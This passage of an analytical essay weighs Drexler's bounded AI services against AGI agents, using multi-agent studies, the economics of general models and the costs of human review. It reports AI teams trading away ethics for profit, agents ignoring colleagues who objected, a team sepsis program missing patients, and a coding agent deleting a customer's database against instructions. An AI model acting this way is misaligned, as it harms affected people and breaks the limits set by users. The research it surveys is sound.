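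These figures are illustrative, and they overstate the disadvantage of teams, since a single agent that takes twenty steps will also make mistakes. Only errors caused by dividing the work, such as an instruction that omits something the next system needed, are a disadvantage of using services. The number of errors that remain also depends heavily on the checker. Software that verifies a mathematical proof will catch nearly every error, whereas a reviewer that runs on the same model as the worker may miss the same errors the worker did.

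### Controlled comparisons

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments comparing a single language-model agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, the agents work alone and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate with one another. A *hybrid* team combines an orchestrator with some direct contact between the agents.

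The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. They used the same prompts and tools throughout, and gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning so that it had as much computing power as a team. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when the best and worst kinds of team did the tasks instead.

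| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and teams, the change was −0.3 per cent, but results varied among them. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do this work in sequence and explored each part less thoroughly.

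The Minecraft tasks involved making objects, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took an instant to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used up its budget on messages.

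Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed on about 45 per cent of the tasks. This suggests that better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, though harder tasks may take their place, as in Shah's account. The formula they fitted to their results explained only a little over a third of the variation in performance on configurations held out of the fit, but it picked the best design for 87 per cent of them.

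One of their results resembles the calculation about handoffs. Records of the agents' work suggest that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams but 4.4 in centralised ones, where the orchestrator could catch them. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams failed at the final task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Both the teams and the single agent in this comparison are services by Drexler's definition. The single agent has a task, a budget and a stopping point, so its success at planning shows that dividing up a job can hurt performance, but gives no evidence that open-ended goals are useful. Based on the table, a company could buy teams for financial analysis and single agents for planning, and never want an AGI agent. The results do support Ngo's claim that many complex tasks do not divide well, and Hanson's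 view that the efficient size depends on the work.

The equal computing budgets make the experiment fair, but they remove a major practical reason to use a team, which is to use more computing than one agent could in the time available. Adding agents also has limits. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the tokens per agent and the total went up.

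Much larger teams may still be useful where the result is easy to check. Proving a famous mathematical conjecture is a very ambitious task, but it is bounded because the work ends with a proof. A computer can check that proof, so thousands of agents could follow bad ideas without spoiling the result. A company's strategy can't be checked this way, and it may take years to learn whether it was right.

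### Requirements that belong to nobody

A team can complete every part of a job and still neglect a requirement that applies to the whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using ten business-consulting assignments and two software projects, all of which involved a conflict between ethics and profit or cost. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, consulting teams scored 0.55 higher than a single agent on business goals and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1.

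The transcripts help explain the difference. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. Some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them. The teams gained part of their advantage by doing things a single agent would not do, so their higher business scores are poor evidence that they are more capable. Shen and colleagues also found that the gap depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in consulting but persisted in a project to build a news recommender. They found no comparable general gap with two OpenAI models.

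In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and possible fixes. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety target. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that brings the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

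In one condition a single agent did the whole project, and in the other a project manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second project, again a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

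Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results less well. The study covered only Anthropic's models.

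Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis project with the two most capable models, but it was unreliable overall. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system, together with making one programmer a safety lead who could change any file to meet it. On the sepsis project, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

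The safety lead did part of the job of Ngo's overseer, because it needed to understand the entire project and had authority over all the work. To that extent, the experiment supports his suspicion that a divided system needs some component that understands the whole. But the lead was another copy of the same model with a different instruction, and its authority ended when the program was finished.

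## Does the market favour general models over specialised ones?

In the experiments on AI teams, the managers, programmers and safety leads were all copies of general-purpose models that differed only in their instructions. In 2019 Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. If general models keep taking over narrow jobs, the market is not necessarily heading towards AGI agents, because a model can be competent at many tasks without having open-ended goals. The economics of broad competence still matter because they affect how much of an AGI agent already exists before anyone sets out to build one.

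### Why breadth can be cheaper

A developer can spread the cost of training a general model over many uses by selling the same model to lawyers, programmers and chemists.

The tasks also overlap. A program that summarises contracts and one that answers complaints both need grammar, common sense and some idea of what people want, and separately trained models must each learn all of this. Drexler gives an early example of a shared model in section 21 of his report. Google trained a single translation model on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than a model for one pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models.

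In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo gave two reasons for merging services: they overlap, and a merged system might learn new tasks without retraining. He thought such a system would be "the same sort of AGI that we're usually worried about" and no longer a service.

The economic part of this argument has held up better than its last step. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers showed that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. An accountant can now show a model five invoices with the right codes and have it code the sixth. The model adapts only while the examples are in its input, so it can learn a job quickly without acquiring a goal that outlasts the job.

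Carlsmith's point about available techniques gives another reason to build general models, which is that some jobs have too little data to train a specialist. Nobody has millions of records of well-designed railway systems, for example, or of good decisions by chief executives. Carlsmith thought that developers might instead train broad planners and adapt them to each job. Developers did face pressure towards breadth, but they got much of it by training networks to predict text and trained them on multi-step tasks afterwards, so the model did not have to start out as an agent.

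Carlsmith also compares general systems to a phone. People carry one phone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone, although the best dedicated version of each is better than the phone's. Photographers still buy cameras, and the same split between convenience and quality appears in AI.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and a specialist model for each task costs $2 million. If both kinds do the job equally well and cost the same to run, the general model is cheaper once there are more than 50 tasks. For 200 tasks, the specialists would cost $400 million, four times as much as the general model. If the general model also needs $0.5 million of adaptation for each task, the threshold rises to 100 ÷ (2 − 0.5), or about 67 tasks.

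The calculation changes once somebody has built the general model. The $100 million is gone either way, so for each task the only question is whether a specialist would save enough in running costs to repay its own development. It does so if:

number of uses × saving per use > cost of the specialist

If a general model costs 1 cent per use and a small specialist costs a tenth of that, the specialist saves 0.9 cents per use. A specialist that costs $2 million to develop would then pay for itself after about 222 million uses. But a developer who can adapt an existing small model for $2,000 recovers that cost after only about 222,000 uses.

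| Job | Uses | Saving in running costs | Worth a $2 million specialist? | Worth a $2,000 adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional market reports | 1,000 | $9 | No | No |
| Sorting a retailer's emails | 5 million | $45,000 | No | Yes |
| Screening posts on a large social network | 1 billion | $9 million | Yes | Yes |

One market can therefore support both kinds of model. General models are used for the many jobs that come up too rarely to justify a specialised model, and specialised models for the jobs that come up constantly. When general models get cheaper, switching to a specialised one saves less, so a job has to come up more often to justify it. Cheaper adaptation has the opposite effect.

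Customers also face a different choice from developers. A law firm that wants its contracts summarised compares the price of using an existing model with the cost of commissioning its own, rather than weighing $100 million against $2 million as a developer would. It may buy a system that can also answer questions about organic chemistry, because that is the cheapest way to get the summaries. The purchase is evidence that breadth is cheap to supply, but not that the firm wanted it.

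### Specialists that general models overtook

The worked example assumes that general and specialised models are equally good. In practice, general models have often been better as well as more convenient, even in fields where developers had built specialised models.

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right and BloombergGPT 43 per cent. Narrower models did better against GPT-4. A much simpler system, trained only to pick out the names of people and organisations in financial documents, still beat GPT-4 at that task.

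Something similar happened in medicine. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with additional medical training, scored up to 86.5 per cent on a set of US medical licensing questions in 2023. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 without any additional medical training. For each question, their program added similar questions that GPT-4 had already solved to the prompt, along with the reasoning. It then collected several answers, with the options in a different order each time, and chose the most common one.

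OpenAI trained a custom model on US court decisions for Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms. OpenAI reported in 2024 that lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time. By May 2025, Harvey reported that seven newer models from the large AI companies outperformed the system it had first entered in its own legal benchmark. It began to offer models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's. Harvey's customers buy a narrow product with a general model inside it, so counting only products or only models would misrepresent the market.

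Mathematics is a less one-sided case. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. A year later, general-purpose reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. But Aristotle, Harmonic's specialised system for writing computer-checkable proofs, also solved five. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, one of its general models, sets new records on a range of mathematics and science tests. It also says Astra works directly inside specialist software to inspect data, so a general model can replace one specialised system and increase the use of another.

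These comparisons do not isolate the effect of breadth, because OpenAI probably spent far more on training GPT-4 than Bloomberg spent on BloombergGPT. A financial model with the same budget might have outperformed GPT-4. But the larger budget is partly a result of breadth, since a company that can sell to every industry can afford more training than one that sells only to banks.

### Protein design as a harder test

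General models should be less likely to displace specialised ones in protein design, which has little to do with ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Scientists usually design new proteins with a series of specialised models. One generates a shape, another finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and others predict whether the sequence will.

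In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could do much of this work using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools. For the main laboratory experiment, researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. The model wrote code to generate shapes for these small proteins. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then proposed the sequences, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make.

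The laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Of those 35, 18 were for one target and only one was for another. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model that generates protein shapes, had reported higher rates. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that such rates are hard to compare. A laboratory that makes only its most promising candidates will have a higher rate, and teams differ in what they count as binding.

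In this experiment the general model took over one stage of an otherwise specialised process. In another, GPT-6.2 took over a different stage, proposing a sequence for each shape the researchers gave it. For small proteins already known to bind, successes ranged from 75 in 88 attempts for one target to 8 in 59 for another. For three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 sequences produced proteins that bound.

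Computer tests allow a more direct comparison with specialists. The table combines results reported by Infobae and by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The "research model" is an unreleased OpenAI model.

| Task | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% (research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Design a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% (research model) | 17.1% (Proteina) |
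| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a whole protein's shape from its sequence, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.38 (research model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general models did clearly better than the specialised ones on two of these tests, about the same on one and much worse on the last, but they are improving quickly on that one. HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功* (2026) gives scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for the research model.

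Anthropic's models have produced similar results to OpenAI's. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in the journal *Nature*, describes a test in which Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, had language models predict the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. Anthropic's latest Claude models did better than specialised models trained on large collections of protein sequences.

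Some scientists suspect that general models are partly reproducing what they saw in training, which would matter to a buyer who wants a protein unlike any known one. The laboratory results give some evidence against this suspicion. HeadTopics reports that the sequence experiments used unpublished structures. Of the 123 proteins that bound in those experiments, 38 matched the original sequence at only 30 to 50 per cent of positions.

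OpenAI's practical case for a general model is largely about convenience. Each specialised model accepts particular kinds of input, and a new kind may require changes to the software or further training. With GPT-6.2, researchers could switch tasks by rewriting the prompt. This is Ngo's reuse argument applied to biology. Researchers may choose a general model even when it is only as good as a specialised one, because it saves them from setting up a new system.

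That advantage has not made specialised models obsolete. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, says that key stages still need them. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects them to remain better at most individual tasks. OpenAI has also built its own specialised model, GPT-4b micro, for work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. It started with a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o, then trained it on proteins together with information about their evolution and function.

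Other developers have built models that are general within one field, such as biology. *AMix-2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Tsinghua University, presents a single model of text and protein sequences that can reason about proteins and design them. The model replaces several task-specific ones but is still specialised compared with GPT-6.2.

### Small models inside agents

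Some of the best opportunities for specialised models are inside agents that now run on general ones. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA argue that most agents use only a small part of what their large model can do. Much of the work is repetitive, such as turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program. A small model trained thoroughly on one format may do this more reliably than a large model trained on many.

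The NVIDIA researchers call a model "small" if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimate that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. Adapting the smaller model takes only a few hours on a graphics processor.

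They also describe how to convert an existing agent to use small models. Its developer records the requests the agent sends to its large model, removes private data and groups the requests into recurring tasks. For each task, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough to adapt a small model, which then handles those requests. The large model's answers can serve as training data, so a company can use a general model to train the specialised models that replace it.

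But computation is only part of the cost. A large provider keeps its processors busy by combining requests from many customers, while a company running its own specialised model may leave its processors idle for most of the day. If the company pays for a processor around the clock and uses it 5 per cent of the time, each use costs 20 times as much as it would at full capacity, which could cancel the whole saving from specialisation. The company also has to pay people to maintain the system. The NVIDIA researchers accept that these objections are serious and that whether a specialised model is cheaper will vary from case to case.

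They also concede that new generations of agents still used general models, which they blame on heavy investment in central computing facilities, benchmarks that reward general ability and a lack of publicity for small models. Those explanations are plausible, but one would also expect customers to choose general models if they were cheaper after counting staff time and idle hardware. Customers' actual choices are better evidence about the market of 2025 than a calculation of what they ought to prefer.

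Even after a successful switch to specialised models, general models would still have an important role. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning or safety-critical judgements. A developer would still have to build the large model and recover its cost from fewer, harder requests.

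### Broad knowledge and bounded tasks

Drexler addressed the worry about breadth before large language models made it pressing. In Section 21 of his report, he returns to his example of a translation system that knows about everything but only translates. Developers can restrict a system by limiting what it knows or by training it to do one task.

The training examples, the measure of success and the limits on computing define the task of translation implicitly, so nobody has to write a formal definition. Drexler also expected specialists' knowledge to overlap. A module for chemistry textbooks would benefit from mathematical texts, and one for the history of chemistry would benefit from both chemistry and general history. Developers would choose the boundaries between modules for efficiency and would not need to restrict what any module knows. His view therefore never required narrow knowledge,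 although he did expect more separate systems than the market has produced.

Today's general models fit this reply only in part. A dedicated translation model has broad knowledge but is trained only to translate, so it produces translations regardless of how much chemistry it has learned. A general model is also trained broadly, and its limits on a particular job come from the prompt, the tools it can use and the budget, all of which its user can change within minutes. Drexler left open how many tasks resemble translation. He also warned that equally broad understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint.

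The success of general models is therefore strong evidence against his forecast of how developers would build services, but only weak evidence against his claim about what people want from those services. A bank that replaces its financial model with a general one still wants answers about company reports, and a laboratory that uses GPT-6.2 wants a protein that binds to its target. Neither is paying for a model that pursues an open-ended goal, and such a goal would not improve their results merely because the model is general.

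General models do weaken Drexler's position indirectly, by making an AGI agent less expensive to build. If the market consisted entirely of specialised models, anyone who wanted such an agent would have to pay the $100 million for a general model alone. Where general models are already widely sold, customers who use them for contracts, invoices and proteins have covered that cost. The builder then needs to add only what is missing, such as lasting memory, access to tools and an open-ended goal.

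## Does economic competition push humans out of the loop?

Competition clearly rewards companies that let AI systems do more without supervision, but it is much less clear that companies gain from giving these systems goals that never end.

### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first written in 2016, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. It argues against Karnofsky's idea of tool AI, which displays its results and leaves every action to a person.

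One reason is that people are slow. Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which some steps get faster and others don't. If people take a share *h* of the original time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including 10 minutes of human checks. If an AI system does the other 90 minutes of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 minutes and the whole job takes 10.9 minutes. The job is only about 9 times faster, and the human checks take up about 92 per cent of its time.

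The incentive to drop the checks has also grown. Before the company had the AI system, dropping them would have made the job about 11 per cent faster. Now it would cut the job from 10.9 minutes to 0.9, making it 12 times faster.

But the company can also check only some of the jobs. If it checks one in ten, the average job takes 1.9 minutes, about 53 times faster than the original. It can also hire more reviewers to work in parallel, which raises output but adds wages and doesn't shorten the wait for any one job. The pressure to remove human reviewers is therefore greatest where each decision has to wait for the one before and a short delay is expensive. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

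Gwern adds that people can make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. This is a good argument for removing people from chess, where the programs are much stronger and everyone can see who won. It is weaker for work such as running a hospital, where it is harder to measure whether the human helped.

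### Agents that choose what to look up

Gwern's other reason is that agents think better. A system that has learned to choose actions can choose what to compute, what to look up and which examples to learn from. For instance, an image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat gains little from another random photo, which will probably show a dog. It would learn more if it could choose photos of cats. The advantage is greater for a robot arm learning to grip objects. Random movements almost never end in a successful grip, so a system trained only on a record of them has almost no successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, observes the result and adjusts can improve with each attempt.

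Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can act as a tool by taking no action except to communicate, so agents are a superset of tools.

This is correct as a statement about what is possible, because adding options cannot make the best option worse. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and enough time to benefit from exploring. The proof also leaves out the risk to the buyer. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database, even though it had the option of doing nothing and the customer had told it to make no changes. A tool would have displayed the command and given the customer a chance to refuse.

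Gwern also uses the word "action" broadly in this argument, counting even attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weights some parts of its input more than others. By that standard, an ordinary translation model is already something of an agent, even though it only returns text.

Reasoning models have since provided much better evidence for the second argument than Gwern had in 2016. OpenAI trained its o1 model to work through problems at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. It then used the same method to teach o3, released in 2025, when to search the web or run a program. Results on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of questions whose answers are hard to find online but easy to check, show how much such training can matter. Web access alone helped GPT-4o very little, raising its score from 0.6 per cent to 1.9 per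 cent. Deep Research, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to browse over many steps, answered about half of the questions. It also had a stronger underlying model and had trained on similar questions, so browsing skill does not explain the whole difference.

Gwern was therefore right that agency can improve answers. But although Deep Research acts as an agent while it works, it finishes by giving its user a report and leaves the user to decide what to do about it, as a tool in Karnofsky's sense would. A company can get the better answers while only letting the system read and compute. Whether this sort of training also gives models unintended goals is a question about safety more than about demand.

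### The redundant chief executive

Carlsmith's argument from usefulness depends less on speed. He describes planning with a model of the world as a powerful and general way to get results, especially in unfamiliar situations that allow little trial and error. A company can't launch the same product a thousand times to find the right price, so it has to predict how customers and competitors will react. Many of the smaller jobs in a launch, such as gathering information and allocating money, also benefit from planning. Strategic awareness helps too, because a system that negotiates for the company needs to know who could block the deal.

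Against this, Carlsmith says that tasks such as translation don't seem to need a strategic planner, that highly specialised systems may not need to be planners either, and that the risks may put some buyers off. But he thinks doing without strategic planners altogether would substantially limit what AI can do for people.

Ngo applies the efficiency argument to chief executives. He sees no reason to keep one who can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it. He then expects the company's narrow systems to merge into a single system that makes decisions and acts on them. The company might well give that system an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

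Shah disagreed about how quickly AI would replace the human executive. He thought people would keep making nearly all important decisions for a long time, because an AI adviser would do most of the thinking and a person would only need to check that its plan made sense. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, following the directions but watching for closed roads. Ngo replied that in such a company the AI is the chief executive and the humans are the board of directors. Shah answered that people have significant control over today's chief executives.

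In Ngo's story, the executive becomes redundant, the systems merge, and the merged system receives an unbounded goal. Efficiency explains the first step and perhaps the second, but not the third, because a board could give an AI chief executive a budget, a list of permitted actions and targets for the year, much as boards do with human executives. Company law also keeps people formally in charge. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person.

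However, formal control may give the board little real influence if it renews the AI's targets every year without understanding the AI's work. Ngo's example is also well chosen, because a company has no planned end and its shareholders want the profits to continue. If demand for an AI with an open-ended goal arises anywhere in the economy, the top of a company is a likely place for it.

### Is full automation inevitable?

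*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) claims that agents able to replace workers completely will inevitably be built because they will be far more useful than tools. All three writers founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, and Barnett also updated Drexler's model in 2023.

Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited. For the long run, they compare a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner, who still has to be in the room, with a thousand robots that can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They also conclude from the history of invention that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever any one person or country decides. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for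 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

These cases are good evidence that a useful invention is hard to prevent, but weaker evidence about which of several possible designs people will adopt. Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects the Mechanize essay's determinism and argues that society can speed up some technologies relative to others.

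The essay's account of exceptions also leaves room for Drexler's view. According to the essay, the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons were much harder to restrict because nothing else has the same power. By this test, society can do without AGI agents if AI services are a close substitute for them. Drexler claims they are and his critics disagree, but the history of aluminium and telephones isn't enough to show who is right.

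The cleaning example shows why a hotel might want robots that work without people, but it doesn't settle the question either, because each robot still has a room to clean and is finished when the room is clean.

### What customers buy and how they use it

Companies have begun to pay a lot for autonomy, above all in programming. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, over twice what it had been at the start of January. Cursor, which sells a rival product, had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025.

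Other work was slower to change. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business, but no more than 10 per cent said so for any single function, such as marketing or finance. Programming suits agents unusually well because automatic tests catch many errors and developers can undo a bad change. If competition removes people from the loop, it will probably do so in programming first.

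By early 2026, a small number of Claude Code users were leaving the agent alone for much longer than before, though most use was brief. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked before it stopped or its user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

New users let Claude Code run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for problems.

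Where users still approved each step, their approval often meant little. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. It then released a mode in which another AI model judges whether an action is safe enough to run. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But it suggests that the approvals take a lot of effort for what they achieve, which is Gwern's point about people in the loop.

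These figures describe one company's product nearly a year ago, and programmers may be more comfortable with agents than other workers are. The figures suggest only that many people stop approving each step when doing so becomes tedious and mistakes are easy to reverse.

### How much work can agents do alone?

The best-known measure of autonomous work comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length, called the model's *time horizon*, is the time a person takes, and the model may finish much sooner. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of the following estimates, and the last comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

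| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |

The recent figures are very uncertain. Lee reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of METR's hardest tasks and there were too few harder ones to find its limit. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

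Equal multiples on this scale don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

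For a company deciding whether to remove its reviewers, an AI's success rate matters more than the length of the tasks it can complete. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent standard doesn't measure reliable performance. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview falls to about 4 hours when the standard is 80 per cent. One attempt in five still fails at that length, and a person or another system has to identify the failures.

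METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few punish a mistake severely. Those are also conditions under which an employer could most easily do without a human supervisor.

Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. On this internal work, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. He finds gaps of 33 and 41 times between the internal figures and estimates on METR's scale. Part of the difference arises because the internal tasks are timed by experts who know the company's code, but this can't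 explain all of it, since such an expert may need about a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer would take.

Two other tests come closer to paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The projects took people about 29 hours on average. The best agent at launch produced work that a client would accept on only 2.5 per cent of them. That result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but it was far below what one might have expected from the time horizons of 2025.

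Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, grades software changes by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent in November, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. An agent at that level is very useful to a maintainer who reviews its work, but accepting all its changes without review would let in a lot of bad code.

### Why some people stay in the loop

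The cost of review and the cost of mistakes can be compared directly. For a company that cares only about money, a human check is worth keeping if:

chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one job out of 1,000, a reviewer catches half of these errors, and each review costs $5. If an error costs $1,000, reviewing saves an average of 50 cents per job, which is less than the review costs, so the company should stop reviewing. If an error costs $1 million, reviewing saves an average of $500 per job. Even if the agent became 50 times more reliable, reviewing would still save $10 per job, twice what it costs.

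Competition can remove people from some decisions and leave them in others for a long time. It may remove them from very small purchases, for example. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, the economist David Rothschild suggests that AI agents may eventually create markets in tiny transactions, such as pieces of content that cost less than a cent. A person who earned $30 an hour and spent one minute on each purchase would add 50 cents to its price, so such a market can't exist with a human in the loop.

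The law makes companies bear many of the costs of their systems' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But liability doesn't always make human review worthwhile. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, and an airline might choose to pay that from time to time rather than have staff check every conversation.

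Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that safety concerns have kept AI adoption slow where mistakes are serious. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction program that looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals that know of such failures have a selfish reason to keep doctors in charge.

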